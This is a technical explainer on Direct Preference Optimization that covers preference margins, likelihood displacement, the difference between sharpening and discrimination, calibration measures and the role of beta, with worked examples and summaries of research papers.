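The preference margin, $m$ in the DPO loss, is calculated for each training pair. It measures how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers has changed from the reference model. Many training programs log the reward margin, which is $\beta m$.

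In an earlier example, the chosen response went from −12 to −11 and the rejected one from −8 to −10. The preference margin is 3, and at $\beta=0.1$ the reward margin is 0.3. If the same two responses were the options in a test, the answer margin would be −1. Two of the three figures are positive, but the model still picks the wrong answer. (How often tuned models rank the better response first is a matter for the next section.)

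Papers use these names inconsistently. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) uses "log-probability margin" for $\beta m$, and later uses almost the same name for $\beta$ times the current gap, which does not involve a reference model. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference margin" for the current gap and "effective margin" for $m$.

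Comparing reward margins across different values of $\beta$ can mislead. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward margin of 0.5 means a shift of 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 148. At $\beta=0.5$, the same margin means a shift of 1 nat, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In either case, we also need the starting log-probability gap between the two responses to know which one the model now ranks first.

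### The same gain on three questions

Suppose DPO adds 0.5 nats to the answer margin on each of three questions. For each question, this multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the most likely incorrect answer by about 1.65.

| Correct answer before | Strongest wrong answer before | Margin before | Margin after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | +0.35 | Becomes correct |
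| 0.05 | 0.85 | −2.83 | −2.33 | Stays wrong |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.69 | +1.19 | Was already correct |

The margin rises by the same amount on all three questions, and its mean goes from −0.76 to −0.26. Only the answer to the first question changes from incorrect to correct, which raises accuracy from one in three to two in three.

The mean margin can even rise while accuracy falls. If the margin rises by 2.3 nats on the second question, falls by 0.8 on the third and does not change on the first, the mean again rises by 0.5. The margins are then −0.15, −0.53 and −0.11, so the model gets all three wrong.

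When every margin rises by 0.5, accuracy rises by the share of questions whose margins started between −0.5 and 0. If 40 of a test's 1,000 questions are in that range, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points; if 200 are, it rises by 20. The same training could therefore seem much more effective on one benchmark than on another.

The questions whose answers change are the ones the model almost got right. Making the two leading answers equally likely, with the other options unchanged, requires shifting the model's output by a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats on the first question and 0.70 on the second. The smaller shift looks more like a better choice among answers the model already holds than like a new fact.

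However, a near-tie can also come from ignorance, so telling the two apart still requires comparing trained and untrained facts.

### How both responses can lose probability

The margin can grow while both log-probabilities fall. Sasaki and Sato show this in GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model that they trained on 100 preference pairs. The figures are averages over the pairs.

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
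|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap widened by 116.9 nats because the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 178.0 nats, while that of the chosen responses fell by 61.1. A fall of 61.1 nats makes a response more than $10^{26}$ times less likely, yet the change was a large improvement by the measure that DPO optimises.

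The model is old and tiny, and it was trained for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs, whereas an ordinary run lasts one to three epochs. But the log-probability of the chosen responses had already fallen by 33 nats at epoch 100, and other researchers have seen the same pattern in larger models with far less training.

To see why it happens, let $s_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in the model's weights that raises it fastest, and let $s_l$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction $s_w-s_l$. Both responses depend on the same weights, so a step that lowers one also affects the other. Chen and colleagues derive the rates of change, which for DPO are proportional to

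$$\text{chosen: }\|s_w\|^2-s_w\cdot s_l,\qquad \text{rejected: }s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_l\|^2.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $\|s_w-s_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so small enough steps on a single pair never shrink the gap. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $s_w\cdot s_l$ is larger than $\|s_w\|^2$.

Suppose the gradients $s_w$ and $s_l$ have lengths 1 and 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Then $s_w\cdot s_l=1.6$, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes at a rate of −0.6 and that of the rejected response at −2.4, and the gap between them grows at 1.8. If both gradients had length 1, the rates would be +0.2 and −0.2. So the chosen response becomes less probable when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer. This can easily happen if the rejected response has more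 tokens or less probable ones.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain the imbalance differently. They calculate that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the DPO loss becomes more and more sensitive to that probability and less and less sensitive to the chosen response's probability. The calculation is correct, but the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities, so part of this imbalance comes from the choice of units. The calculation also doesn't by itself explain why the chosen response's probability falls.

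*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability is inevitable, but the argument applies to responses that are a fair sample of what the reference model writes. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's own responses is minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. The average log-probability of a fair sample can therefore only fall or stay the same. The chosen responses in a preference dataset are not a fair sample, because someone picked them as the better ones, so the fall is not inevitable. In some experiments described below, the chosen responses became more likely.

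The subtraction $s_w-s_l$ also limits what DPO can teach. Where two responses open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel exactly. Sasaki and Sato computed an example of this difference in five models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each model, more than 90% of its entries were close to zero, compared with between 4% and 20% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. If both replies name Canberra and differ only in tone, training on the pair will probably do little to teach the model that Canberra is the capital.

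### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, some other response must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the name "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen responses' probability, which Lambert calls "preference displacement". They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

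Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token replies. They first fine-tuned three small models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probabilities below are the starting value and the lowest during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
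|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |

The first row is harmless despite looking dramatic, because the model still agrees with the statement. In the last row, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

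A model scores each token by taking the dot product of its internal state and that token's vector. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also raises the scores of other tokens whose vectors line up with that direction.

In this invented two-dimensional example, the first number in each vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. Let "No" be $(-2,0)$, "Never" $(-3,1)$ and "Yes" $(2,0)$. The direction from "Never" to "No" is $(1,-1)$. If the state moves by $(1,-1)$ and the vectors stay fixed, the score of "Yes" rises by 2, while "No" falls by 2 and "Never" by 4. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but the state has also moved towards agreement.

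For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. The score is $H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected responses. This is the same condition as above, with internal states in place of gradients. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses.

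They also showed that displacement can change what a model does. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses sampled from the model itself, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate rose.

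A factual dataset might have the same problem if both responses in a pair are correct and one is merely better written. DPO would then lower the probability of a correct answer, and some of the lost probability could go to a wrong one. This extrapolates from refusals to facts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that the lost probability also goes to whatever was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step of size 1 lowers that token's score by 0.99 and raises the score of each of the others by its own probability. The probabilities become 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The last token lost only 0.008, but the leading token gained 0.09, mostly from the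 two in the middle.

This calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected tokens followed the same words and training could set the scores directly, the two pushes would cancel for every other token and the chosen token would become more likely. But long responses soon diverge, and the downward push then acts after words that do not occur in the chosen response. The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common if another model wrote it.

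Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that were not in the training data, such as rephrasings, unrelated sentences and random strings of words. Nearly everything they tracked became less likely during DPO, except a sequence made by taking the model's most probable token at each position in the chosen response. The log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90.

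The model would not write that sequence itself, because it predicts each token from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the sequence's own earlier tokens. The rise in the sequence's probability does show that the model's predictions became much more peaked. This sharpening favours whatever the model already preferred, so if its leading answer was wrong, it becomes more confident in that wrong answer.

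In the same experiment, rephrasings of the chosen responses lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones, although neither had appeared in training. So the preference DPO taught carried over to new wordings.

Yan and colleagues trained a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell, and the lost probability went to the two unseen responses. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started out fairly likely, as they would if the model had written them itself.

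These destinations are compatible, since a response can be outside the pair, already likely, and close to the direction of the update. The training loss measures none of them. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that much of the fall in a response's probability comes from a few outlying tokens. We therefore can't tell from a total fall of many nats whether the word that states the fact is almost unchanged or accounts for most of the fall.

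### When selecting and writing come apart

Multiple-choice scoring compares only the listed options, so it cannot detect probability that has moved to unlisted answers. For example, a program might score four cities as continuations of "The capital of Australia is", using these invented probabilities.

| Continuation | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Sydney | 0.35 | 0.02 |
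| Melbourne and Perth together | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Anything not listed | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The answer margin rises from −0.15 to +1.10, so the model's answer is now marked correct. Canberra's share of the probability on the listed options rises from 40% to 60%, but its actual probability falls by four fifths. If the 0.90 of probability on unlisted answers is mostly on "the city of Canberra", the drop is harmless. If it is mostly on "Brisbane", the model now selects the right answer from the list but hardly ever writes it when answering freely.

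A measured probability can also fall because the model writes the same answer differently. Measuring only the exact token "Yes" would suggest that Llama-3-8B had almost stopped agreeing with the statements, when it had mostly switched to other ways of writing the same word. Letter scoring has the same problem, because a model that has learned to begin its replies with "The" may put very little probability on A, B, C or D.

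A tester can report the total probability of the listed options before and after training (0.75 and 0.10 in the table), and can also have the model write its own answers. The second check matters more on tasks where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, and points out that displaced probability is more likely to do harm there.

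### Protecting the chosen response

Ren and Sutherland proposed an early remedy: fine-tune on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones no longer start out unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT picked the resulting answers over those from the ordinary procedure 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

Several papers change the training itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a different one and reports less displacement, with scores close to DPO's on standard benchmarks. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the loss but uses an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions, because its analysis traces squeezing to those regions.

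Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, reward calibration, that follows from the rates of change given earlier. It strengthens the push on the chosen response and weakens the push on the rejected one until the ratio of the two pushes equals $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 2, this multiplies the first push by 1.41 and the second by 0.71. The log-probability of the chosen response then rises at a rate of 0.28 instead of falling at 0.6, and that of the rejected response falls at 0.57 instead of 2.4. The gap between them grows about half as fast as before.

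In the experiments, calibrated runs more often lowered the log-probability of rejected responses while keeping that of chosen responses level or raising it, though sometimes only after a short initial phase. The effect on test scores varied widely. For Mistral-7B, the average over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4, and the ARC score rose from 22.7% to 60.9%.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because 22.7% on ARC is about what random guessing would give. The uncalibrated DPO run had failed badly, while most other training methods scored about 36 on average without calibration. But the DPO run scored normally on GSM8K and on one of the multiple-choice tests, so a fault in the run or its scoring seems at least as likely as lost knowledge.

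Qwen2.5-7B gives a fairer test because its uncalibrated run was healthy. Calibration raised its average score from 44.8 to 45.3, while ARC fell slightly and GSM8K rose by one point. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the individual scores. Protecting the chosen response can rescue a bad run, but these results give little evidence that it helps a healthy model answer more questions correctly.

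## Greater confidence and better discrimination

An answer margin can grow because the model has become more confident in the answer it already preferred, or because it now prefers a different one. The phrase "DPO sharpens discrimination" conflates these changes. Sharpening makes a probability distribution more peaked, without necessarily changing the top-ranked answer. Discrimination means ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and it improves only if the model reverses some wrong rankings.

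Lowering the temperature sharpens a model's choices without training it or changing its discrimination. The temperature is the number by which the text-generation program divides the model's token scores before turning them into probabilities. Halving it doubles the log-probability gap between any two tokens, which is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one.

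Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. At half the temperature these become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The gap between A and B grows from 0.29 to 0.58 nats, but the order is the same. If A is correct, the answer margin has doubled. If B is correct, the margin has gone from −0.29 to −0.58, and the model is now more confident in the same mistake. Accuracy stays exactly the same on any test that takes the most probable letter. (For responses of many tokens the rule is only approximate, because the program rescales after each token.)

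Accuracy can change if the program samples a letter according to the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. Suppose the model gives the four letters probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on each of 100 questions, and the correct letter ranks first on 60 of them, second on 25, third on 10 and last on 5. A sampled letter is correct 34% of the time on average, and halving the temperature raises this to 41%. The model still ranks the correct letter first on the same 60 questions, so a tester who sampled answers could mistake sharpening for learning.

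### Three measures on five questions

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the better response at least as much probability as the worse one. It measures how well the model discriminates between answers, but not how confident it is.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. To compute it, we pair every question the model got right with every question it got wrong. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the model was more confident on the question it got right, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means confidence separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

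Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. We sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, and for each bin $B_b$ compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\right|.$$

The table gives the probability of the correct option on five invented questions with two options each. The model's confidence is the probability of whichever option it picks. The ECE uses two bins, above and below a confidence of 0.7.

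| | Before | Temperature halved | One ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Question 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Question 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Question 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Question 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Ranking accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

At the start, the model gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right and questions 4 and 5 wrong, so the AUROC is based on six matches between a right and a wrong answer. Confidence is higher on the right answer in five of them. The exception is question 3 against question 4, because the model has a confidence of 0.60 in its right answer to question 3 and 0.75 in its wrong answer to question 4. For the ECE, the three answers above 0.7 have an average confidence of 0.82 and two of them are right, a gap of 0.15. The two answers below 0.7 have an average confidence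 of 0.575 and one is right, a gap of 0.075. Weighting the gaps by 3/5 and 2/5 gives an ECE of 0.12.

Halving the temperature nearly doubles the ECE and does not change the other two measures. Reversing the ranking on question 5 raises ranking accuracy, but AUROC falls to chance because the model is fairly confident in its one remaining mistake. The ECE also rises, since the model is now right on both questions where it was unsure. Five questions are too few for stable figures, but AUROC can fall in the same way on real tests. Training that corrects near misses leaves the confident mistakes in place, so a model can get better at choosing answers while its confidence gets worse at predicting its errors.

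### How often tuned models ranked the better response first

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy in the open models of the time. Most of the preference-tuned ones, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. (On UltraFeedback a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which is much harder than ranking a pair.)

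On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four tuned models ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly by total log-probability, worse than guessing. Length probably explains much of this, since people often prefer the longer response, and longer responses tend to have lower total log-probability. Dividing by length raised the models' accuracy to 53% or 54%.

The researchers compared these figures with what a perfectly optimised model would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response, the DPO optimum given earlier implies

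$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A chosen response that starts behind the rejected one overtakes it if enough people prefer it, as in the earlier example of an answer 20 nats behind. Across a range of $\beta$ values, the median ideal accuracy was between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and on whether the calculation corrected for length. The real models fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal figures are rough because the formula gives infinite odds when raters are unanimous, so the researchers had to substitute a share slightly below one.

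They also tracked how the model's rankings of 1,000 training pairs changed during a DPO run on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it ranked wrongly at the start. The loss had fallen mostly because reward margins had grown on pairs the model already ranked correctly. So this run mainly produced greater confidence, with a small gain in discrimination.

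GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B behaved similarly, but all three models were trained on a single dataset of open-ended conversations. The hardest pairs to learn were also much longer than the easy ones. Factual answers of a few words will often start with a much smaller gap, so these results may understate how easily DPO can correct them.

### Why the loss can fall while a ranking stays wrong

The loss depends on the preference margin $m$, which measures movement from the reference model. Suppose the reference model places the chosen response $c$ nats behind the rejected one, so the gap starts at $-c$. After training, the gap is $m-c$, and the ranking is correct only if $m\ge c$. Putting $m=c$ into the loss gives the condition that Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove:

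$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\ln\sigma(\beta c).$$

| Chosen response starts behind by | Loss needed to rank it first at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.644 |
| 4 nats | 0.513 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 |

All four pairs start with a loss of 0.693. The first becomes correct after a modest fall in loss, but the last becomes correct only when its loss is close to zero. A pair that starts 4 nats ahead stays correct even if its loss rises to 0.91.

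The average loss is even less informative. Suppose a dataset has two pairs, and the chosen response starts 4 nats ahead in one and 20 nats behind in the other. Training moves these gaps to 14 ahead and 15 behind. The preference margins are then 10 and 5, and the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.394. The "reward accuracy", the share of pairs with a positive $m$, is 100% because the chosen response has gained on the rejected one in both pairs, but ranking accuracy is still 50%.

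*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) bases its theory on the same measure of movement, with half credit for pairs whose odds have not changed. An untrained copy of the reference model therefore scores exactly 50%, regardless of how many pairs it ranks correctly. So a rise in reward accuracy from 50% to 80% during training is no evidence that the model used to rank half of the pairs wrongly, or that it now ranks 80% of them correctly.

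Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* takes the argument further by replacing the DPO loss with a simpler one. This loss is zero once the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's is at least as large as it was under the reference model. If the reference model places the chosen response 4 nats behind the rejected one, a new model that does the same has zero loss. If the reference model places it 4 nats ahead, the new model must keep it at least 4 nats ahead to have zero loss. Cho concludes that DPO learns mostly from pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly.

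This claim is too strong for ordinary DPO. Cho gives the reference gap its own coefficient, $\gamma$, and the imbalance he describes appears when $\gamma$ is larger than $\beta$, but in ordinary DPO the two are equal. Cho also writes that the original loss would start very close to zero, but it starts at 0.693, with equal weight on every pair whether or not the model ranks it correctly. DPO does push the model to correct wrong rankings, but it gives no special credit for reversing one, and it keeps pushing on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

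Weakening the reference term could force more reversals, but it may also make the model's own responses worse. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained versions of Pythia 2.8B with nine strengths of this term, from zero to twice the usual value, and had GPT-4 judge their responses to 500 prompts. While the model stayed close to its reference, its accuracy at ranking given responses and GPT-4's ratings of its own responses rose together. As it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the ratings fell.

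DPO can also make a ranking worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a model with three possible responses and only one parameter, so the model can't represent every ordering. When the data contained ten comparisons of each pair of responses, DPO raised the average reward. When the numbers of comparisons were unequal, DPO put the responses in the wrong order and lowered the average reward. Real models have far more parameters, but the example shows that lowering the loss doesn't always improve discrimination.

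Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, responded by giving less weight to the pairs that are difficult for the model. They multiply the loss by $p^{0.05}$, where $p=\sigma(\beta m)$ is the probability that DPO's preference model assigns to the correct preference. For a pair with $p=0.01$, this cuts the weight in the update from 0.99 to about 0.61, while a pair with $p=0.5$ is hardly affected. In a comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for length, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 54.7% of the time after FocalPO and 48.2% after DPO. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 22.5% and 20.6%. Giving more weight to the difficult pairs instead produced worse results than ordinary DPO.

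These results don't show that FocalPO improves discrimination. The win rates measure how much a judge likes the responses, and FocalPO counts a pair as "incorrect" when $m$ is negative, which doesn't always mean that the chosen response is less probable than the rejected one. The two weightings also differed in strength, with an exponent of 1 for difficult pairs and 0.05 for easy ones, so comparing them is not quite fair.

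### Certainty about translations of equal quality

A model has no basis for a confident preference between two equally good responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested DPO on such pairs. They sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. For each sentence, they paired the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie.

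They trained one model on clear pairs alone and another on both types, then tested them on 3,980 new pairs of each type. The table gives the mean reward margins and standard deviations at $\beta=0.1$.

| Training data | Margin on new clear pairs | Margin on new tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |

A reward margin of 13 corresponds to a preference probability above 99.999%. After training on clear pairs alone, the model gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. The mean margin was near zero because large margins in opposite directions cancelled out. When the training data included tied pairs, more of the probabilities were near 0.5.

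The experiment shows both changes in the same model. The mean margin on clear pairs was well above zero for sentences the model had not trained on, so DPO had taught it to favour better translations. But it had become just as confident on tied pairs, where it had almost no basis for a preference. A human reader may still find one of two translations with the same BLEURT score better, but that would hardly justify near-certainty on most tied pairs.

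Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO usually made the models worse at translation. Developers who want good translations therefore have a reason to leave ties out, even though doing so makes the preference probabilities unreliable.

### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Similar overconfidence appears on exam questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found calibration errors of 14% to 20% in models trained with RLHF or DPO. They trace this to "preference collapse", in which a model favours the more popular response more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, for instance, the model may give it 99% of their combined probability. On a multiple-choice question, the model then puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is correct.

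Calibration alone is a poor measure of what a model knows. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of the four letters a probability of 25% on every question, but it would score only 25%. They reduced the tuned models' calibration errors to between 2.4% and 6.5% with further training on questions and answers, but that training can also change which answers a model picks.

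Changing the temperature can't change how a model ranks its answers, so it gives a cleaner test of confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 26.6% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat on medical exam questions. Using labelled questions to choose a better temperature cut the error to 1.8% without changing any of the model's answers, so nearly all of the error came from excess confidence. This is one chat model and not a before-and-after test of DPO, but it shows how misleading confidence can be even when the ranking of answers stays the same.

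*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) still describes the preference-tuned models in its tests, most of them tuned with DPO, as notably overconfident.

### Three kinds of training on the same questions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) directly compared training methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, by supervised fine-tuning, by DPO and by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The training questions came from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, common sense, mathematics and trivia. For tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence as the probability of the selected label divided by the total probability of all the labels. For written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

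| Training | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on both measures. Xie and colleagues explain that it trains a model to match how often each answer occurs in the data, whereas DPO only trains it to widen the gap between two answers relative to the reference model. Calibration error fell after both GRPO and DPO, by more than a quarter after DPO, although Xie and colleagues say in their abstract that both methods made confidence less reliable. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning and was highly overconfident, so the experiment can't show that DPO causes overconfidence in a well-calibrated model.

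On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, DPO reduced calibration error by making the model's answers more accurate. Average confidence was above 99% both before and after DPO, while accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.2%. This brought accuracy closer to confidence, and calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.105. The model had reversed some wrong rankings without becoming noticeably more confident, so DPO improved its discrimination between answers on this task. Each training pair contained the correct label and a randomly chosen wrong one, which directly trained the model to choose between them.

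The lower average AUROC is weaker evidence of harm than it appears. Nearly all of the fall came from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Across the other six tasks, it averaged 0.81 both before and after DPO. The model got only about 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong after training, so its AUROC on that task depends on few mistakes. DPO's main training pairs for GSM8K also matched a correct solution with an empty response, which can't teach a model to tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one.

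The pairs for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, also used empty rejected responses. The chosen responses were correct answers that the model had itself produced, so they gave it little opportunity to learn facts it could not already state. Its accuracy without reference documents was 54.2% before DPO and 53.3% afterwards. It became slightly better at recognising its own mistakes, with AUROC rising from 0.829 to 0.851, but most of its confidence scores were still close to 0 or 1.

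## What beta controls

The coefficient β multiplies the preference margin in the DPO loss. Changing β moves the optimum closer to the reference model or further from it, and also changes the size of the training updates. These effects often work against each other, so it isn't obvious whether a larger β will make DPO change more answers or fewer.

### The price of leaving the reference model

As the coefficient of the KL penalty, β sets a price on moving away from the reference model. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the optimum given earlier satisfies

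$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 1 therefore shifts the log-odds by 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. At $\beta=1$, the same gap shifts the log-odds by 1 nat, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of β, in which lower values allow aggressive updates and higher values keep them conservative.

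How we interpret β depends on the scale of the reward. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that the β in the loss is a ratio, $\lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $s$ measures how noisy the raters are. A weight of 0.1 with a noise level of 1 gives the same loss as a weight of 0.5 with a noise level of 5. Raising β can therefore mean penalising divergence from the reference model more heavily, or assuming that the raters are more consistent. We can't tell which from preference data alone, and most accounts avoid the question by setting $s=1$.

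### The size of each update

The second role of β comes from the gradient. When the preference margin $m$ grows by one nat, the loss falls at a rate of

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

At the start of training $m=0$, so the rate is $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.005 at $\beta=0.01$. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by the gradient times a learning rate, so with the same learning rate the first step is ten times larger at $\beta=0.1$ than at $\beta=0.01$. Kruzhilov checked this on a real model at four values of $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.01, and the size of the first gradient divided by $\beta$ was the same to within about 2%.

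The comparison reverses as the margin grows.

| Preference margin | Push at $\beta=0.1$ | Push at $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.0119 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

The larger β pushes harder at first, but its push fades much sooner as the margin grows, and the two are equal at a margin of about 31 nats. A larger β can therefore look like weaker pressure when judged by how far the model would eventually move, but stronger pressure when judged by the first steps.

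### Where training stops

Kruzhilov combines the two roles in a simple model of when training stops. It assumes that a pair has no further effect once its push falls below some tolerance $\tau$. This one number stands for several things that end real training, including noise in the gradients, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)=\tau$ gives $1+e^{\beta m}=\beta/\tau$, and solving for the margin gives

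$$m^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right).$$

The push can never exceed $\beta/2$ on a pair that the model is learning in the right direction. If β is at most $2\tau$, the push is therefore at or below the tolerance at the start, and the model stays at the reference. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone.

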